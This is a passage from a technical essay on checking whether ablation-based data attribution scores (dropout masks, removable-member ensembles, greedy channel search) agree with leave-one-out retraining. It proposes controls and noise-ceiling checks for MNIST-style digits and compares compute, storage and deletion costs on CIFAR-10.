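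The ablation score and the retraining effect both subtract $L_D(m)$. If a network happens to have an unusually low loss on one digit, both numbers rise, and this alone can produce a correlation. To avoid this, the experimenter can take the ablation scores from 25 of the seeds and the LOO effects from the other 25, then swap the halves and average the two correlations. The ceiling for this comparison is lower because each side averages over fewer seeds.

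#### Two controls

The first control replaces the flipped mask with a random mask that has the same number of units on. About half of those units trained on the removed digit, so a score computed with the random mask should track the digit's LOO effect less well than the real score does. If it tracks the effect equally well, the agreement depends on switching to a different part of the network, no matter which part.

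For the second, the experimenter scores the removed digit using both masks of another digit with the same label. Those masks have no special connection to the removed digit, so apart from the other digit's own influence, the score should average about zero and not predict the LOO effect.

Both controls also work for a search like the one by Maini and colleagues. The experimenter would zero as many random channels as the search found, and then zero the channels it found for another image. If the other image's channels predict the LOO effect just as well, the search has probably found channels that serve a whole class.

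#### The removed image and all the others

Removing a digit usually has a much larger effect on that digit than on others, so the experimenter should report the two kinds of effect separately. If both went into one correlation, a useless method that scored every digit 1 for its effect on itself and 0 for its effect on every other digit could look accurate.

For other digits, it is natural to rank the 50 removals separately for each test digit and average the correlations, as Li and colleagues did. Since removing a digit tends to affect similar digits most, the test set should include some that resemble the removed ones.

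### Agreement in rank, size and sign

Ablation and retraining agree in rank if their correlation is close to the noise ceiling and clearly above the correlations for both controls. With only 50 removals, the estimate for a single test digit is imprecise: an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.61. Adding test digits does not remove this uncertainty, because they all share the same 50 removals.

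Ablation scores can rank examples correctly and still be ten times too large. If they also agree with the LOO effects in size, a line fitted to the LOO effects, with the ablation scores on the horizontal axis, has a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. Noise in the ablation scores flattens the slope, so the experimenter has to average out most of it before fitting the line. The scores should also predict the LOO effects with less error than assuming that removal has no effect. This may be hard for ordinary digits, just as most unlearning methods failed to improve on the untouched network.

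A test of whether the two measures agree in sign should count only effects that stand out from the noise, since the sign of an effect near zero is mostly chance. Nearly all such effects on the removed digit itself will be positive, because leaving a digit out usually raises the loss on it, so agreement there means little. Effects on other digits are more informative. For example, removing a 4 mislabeled as "9" should lower the loss on similar, correctly labeled 4s, and a good ablation score should be negative for them. This would be a demanding test for any method that zeroes channels in a finished network, because zeroing channels usually raises the loss.

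To measure the effect of each of 50 removals on one test digit, the experimenter subtracts the same baseline loss, that of the full network. An error in this baseline doesn't change how the removals rank, but it shifts all 50 effects in the same direction and can reverse the sign of many small ones together. Fifty matching signs on one test digit are therefore much weaker evidence than 50 independent matches would be.

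#### Mislabeled and typical images

The two groups of removed digits also need separate results. Suppose the mislabeled digits have effects on themselves of about 0.8 and the correctly labeled ones have effects near 0. Suppose also that the ablation scores separate the groups equally well but order the digits within each group at random. If the spread within each group is 0.1 for both measurements, the correlation over all 50 digits is 0.94. The ablation scores would then detect wrong labels very well but give no information about which of two correctly labeled digits matters more.

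Agreement is also likely to be worse on ordinary digits. As with the clean picture of a ship, retraining without an ordinary 7 changes the model little, while ablating neurons may also remove what the model learned from other 7s.

Low agreement on ordinary digits could also be due to noise. Suppose the effects of mislabeled digits correlate at 0.5 between single seeds, and the effects of ordinary digits vary a tenth as much but have the same amount of noise. With 50 seeds, the ceiling on agreement is 0.99 for the mislabeled digits and only 0.58 for the ordinary ones. Raising the ceiling for ordinary digits to 0.9 would take more than 400 seeds.

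## The cost of retraining and the cost of ablation

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 affects a classifier's output on a set of other images, called queries. Most of the compute for retraining goes into training the networks, whereas ablation usually takes little compute for training and uses much of its compute later, when the experimenter runs the network with different parts switched off.

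### Training runs

Leave-one-out retraining with a single seed takes one run on all $N$ images and one more for each image left out, which makes $N + 1$ runs, or 50,001 for CIFAR-10. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the runs are independent, so they can go in parallel. But one seed gives only one noisy measurement of each image's average effect. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a standard error of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per image and $N/\sigma^2$ runs for the whole training set. A memorization score with $\sigma = 0.1$ takes about 100 runs per image, or 5 million in total, plus about 100 runs on all the data that serve as the baseline for every image. An error of 0.1 is still large compared with the 0.15 cutoff Feldman and Zhang used to select influential pairs. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 500 million runs.

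Their subsampling method avoids the factor of $N$, because every network helps to score every image. With 4,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data, their bound on the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{0.3 \times 4000} + \frac{1}{0.7 \times 4000} + \frac{e^{-75}}{2} \approx 0.00083 + 0.00036 + 0 = 0.0012.$$

The square root is about 0.035. By the earlier formula, leave-one-out retraining would take about 42 million runs to reach the same error. For an error of 0.1, subsampling takes about 480 runs, regardless of the number of images, while leave-one-out retraining takes 5 million. Roughly a quarter as many runs could be enough for either method, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 1/4.

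Subsampling takes less compute partly because it measures an image's effect within smaller training sets, and more runs would not give the exact leave-one-out effect. An exact Shapley value would take $2^{50{,}000}$ training runs, one for every subset of the $N = 50{,}000$ images. A sampling method that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe usually takes on the order of $N^2$ runs, or 2.5 billion.

Training millions of networks is feasible when they are small. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 3.15 million networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 that held between 10% and 75% of the images. For each query, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from which images were in its training set. Training on half the data took 17 seconds on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, so a machine with eight of them could train 40,000 such networks a day. If training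 time is proportional to subset size, training all 3.15 million took about 350 days of A100 time, or six weeks on that machine.

Training has since become faster. Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a recipe that reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds, whereas a standard network takes about five minutes. At that speed, 4,000 runs take less than four hours on one A100, 50,001 take 46 hours, and 5 million take 190 days. At five minutes per run, 5 million would take 48 years. According to Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026), the AI model Claude Fable 5 later found a 1.83-second recipe, which would reduce the 190 days to 106.

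A faster recipe may also change the effects being measured. Jordan trains networks on each image about ten times, while Maini and colleagues train theirs on each image 50 times. Networks trained so briefly may memorize fewer wrong labels, and their leave-one-out effects would then differ from those of networks trained for longer.

### The size of an ensemble

A removable-member ensemble takes one training run per member, and it needs a different code for every image. Since all the codes must include the same number of members, an ensemble of $n$ members offers the most codes when each code includes half of them, rounded down if $n$ is odd. The ensemble is therefore large enough when

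$$\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} \geq N.$$

Eleven members give 462 codes, which is enough for 384 images, while 10 give only 252. For 50,000 images, 18 members are too few, with 48,620 codes, but 19 are enough, with 92,378. Each additional member nearly doubles the number of codes, so a million images would take 23 members and a billion would take 33.

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford used an ensemble of 16 members for 384 images and one of 22 for 50,000. After each removal, these ensembles have eight and 11 members still running, whereas smaller ones would have six and ten. Each member trains on only half the images, so if training time is proportional to the number of images, 22 members take about as long to train as 11 networks trained on all the images.

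Turn-over dropout and example-tied dropout require only one training run, although Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over ten networks in one experiment to reduce the noise from the masks. Maini and colleagues' greedy search for important channels can be run on an already trained network without further training.

### Work after training

With leave-one-out retraining and one seed, the experimenter runs each query through 50,001 networks, compared with 4,000 for subsampling. Turn-over dropout takes two forward passes per training image for each query, or 100,000 passes per query, about twice as many as leave-one-out retraining.

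Ablation is quick for a single query. Kobayashi and colleagues scored 10,000 training texts against one query in 35 seconds with BERT. Another team had reported that influence functions took ten minutes for the same task on the same model of graphics processor. But scoring all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 against its 10,000 test images would take a billion forward passes. Training on an image once takes roughly as much compute as three forward passes, so a training run with ten passes through the data takes about as much as 1.5 million forward passes. The billion passes would therefore take about as much compute as 670 such runs, even though the network itself needed only one.

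Leaving the early layers unmasked reduces this computation. Their activations on a query are then the same for every mask, so the experimenter can calculate them once and reuse them. But leaving these layers unmasked also allows leakage.

The greedy search also takes little computation for a few images but a lot for a whole training set. The program calculates a new gradient for each channel it switches off, an average of 5.1 for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a clean one. If 10% of the 50,000 images are mislabeled, running the search on every image takes about 730,000 gradient calculations, while training the network took only about 4,900 steps. If the batches in the search are as large as those in training, the full search takes about as much computation as 150 training runs. Repeating it on 30 networks would take about as much computation as 4,500 runs, more than Feldman and Zhang used.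 Maini and colleagues did use 30 networks, but they ran the search on only 2,000 images, which on the same assumption takes about as much computation as four training runs per network.

The computation an ensemble requires depends on what its members produce. If they are classifiers and the ensemble averages their predictions, the experimenter can run each of the 22 members once on a query and save the predictions. Removing a training image then only requires averaging the saved predictions of the members that never trained on it, so 22 forward passes are enough for all 50,000 removals for that query.

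This shortcut does not work for Dai and Gifford's image generators. Each generator averages its members' noise predictions at every step, and the average determines every member's input at the next step. Removing a member changes everything after the first step, so the experimenter has to generate a new picture for each removal.

### When many queries cancel the ensemble's advantage

For a generator, each query is a picture whose training images the experimenter wants to score. Let $T$ be the time to train one network, $t$ the time to generate a picture with one network, and $q$ the number of pictures. Leave-one-out retraining with one seed takes about

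$$NT + qNt.$$

The ensemble takes less time to train but more to run, because about half of its $n$ members take part in generating each new picture. Its total is about

$$nT + qN\,\frac{n}{2}\,t.$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the two totals are equal at

$$q \approx \frac{T}{(n/2 - 1)\,t}.$$

With 22 members, this is $T/(10t)$. The timings in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* allow a rough estimate. Training one digit generator took a few hours, and generating the pictures for all 256 removals took a few minutes. If these times were three hours and three minutes on the same hardware, the ensemble loses its advantage after about 17,000 pictures. Dai and Gifford generated far fewer, at most 100 pictures with a full set of removals from each of their 23 main ensembles.

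The break-even point exists only if the experimenter retrains with few seeds. With 11 seeds for each removal, retraining uses as much compute per picture as the ensemble and far more for training, so the ensemble uses less compute in total for any number of pictures.

Exact ablation can still be slow. With 50,000 images, generating the pictures for every removal took up to a few days for a single original picture. Differential ablation, the faster approximation, does one calculation per member to find how the picture responds to that member's weight. Each calculation runs all 22 members, for a total of 484 member runs per picture, compared with about 550,000 for exact ablation. Each of the 484 runs takes more computation because it also calculates derivatives, but differential ablation still reduces the total computation several hundredfold.

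### The methods compared

The table gives the costs for 50,000 training images. "Existing model" means that someone else has already trained the network in the ordinary way.

| Method | Training runs | Work per query | What it measures | Works on an existing model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one seed | 50,001 | 50,001 forward passes | An image's effect with that seed | Only with its data and training program |
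| Leave-one-out, standard error 0.1 | About 5 million | About 5 million forward passes | An image's average effect over seeds | Only with its data and training program |
| Random 70% subsets | 4,000 | 4,000 forward passes | An image's average effect in smaller training sets | Only with its data and training program |
| Greedy search | None | About 50,000 forward passes, after searches that cost as much as 150 training runs | How much outputs rely on the channels found for an image | Yes |
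| Turn-over dropout | 1 | 100,000 forward passes | The difference between two halves of a masked network | No |
| Example-tied dropout | 1 | 2 forward passes | The combined effect of what the reserved units learned from all images | No |
| Ensemble of classifiers | 19 or more | 22 forward passes with 22 members | The effect of removing an image and reweighting the others | No |
| Ensemble of image generators | 19 or more | 50,000 new pictures, each from 11 of 22 members | The effect of removing an image and reweighting the others | No |

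The work per query for the greedy search is based on switching off each training image's channels in turn and measuring the query's loss. Maini and colleagues measured the effect on the training image itself and on average accuracy, not on individual queries.

### Costs that the number of runs leaves out

The extra networks in a retraining experiment are only for measurement, so the model that people use stays the same. Masks and ensembles change that model and can make it worse. With turn-over dropout, Kobayashi and colleagues' image classifier lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, even after they added ordinary dropout to limit the loss. In 17 of Dai and Gifford's 23 comparisons, the ensemble produced worse images than a single generator, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance. An ensemble of 22 models also takes 22 times as much computation each time someone uses it.

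The experimenter has to choose the masks or codes before training begins, so these methods can't measure what an image did to a model that someone has already released. Training a masked copy on the same data would only measure the image's effect on that copy. Retraining works with any kind of model, but the experimenter still needs the original data and training program. The greedy search needs only the finished network and some images, so it is the only one of these methods that many outsiders can use.

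An ensemble can simulate removing each image in turn because the experimenter switches the members trained on that image back on afterwards. If people ask for their images to be deleted permanently, those members have to stay off. Each deletion switches off about half of the remaining members, so an ensemble of 22 would have about 11 after one deletion and one or two after four. Someone would then have to train new members, which would take more computation than the first few deletions did.

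Jordan's network has 1.97 million weights, which take up about 8 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Keeping all 50,001 networks from a leave-one-out experiment would take about 390 gigabytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for 4,000 networks and less than 0.2 for an ensemble of 22. An experimenter who knows all the queries in advance can save only the losses and discard the networks, but would then have to train them all again to answer a new query. Turn-over dropout takes hardly any extra storage, because the program can regenerate each image's mask from a seed.

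Only retraining can show whether an ablation score matches the effect of leaving an image out, so validating a new ablation method requires some retraining. But the test can use a sample of the images. The test proposed earlier, with 50 removed digits and 50 seeds, takes 2,550 runs. If each run took as long as Jordan's, that would be about two hours and twenty minutes on one A100. Measuring all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 with 50 seeds would take 2.5 million runs. Validation is therefore practical for small image classifiers, and a method that passed could save a great deal of retraining.

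Large language models are harder to retrain repeatedly. *Bergson* (2026) describes a software library for data attribution. It includes a test that compares the summed scores of groups of examples with the results of hundreds of retraining runs. For models too large to retrain that often, the library offers a substitute test, built on invented facts, of whether a method can find the training examples that logically imply a given statement. Finding those examples is useful, but the test does not measure how much the model would change if one of them were missing.
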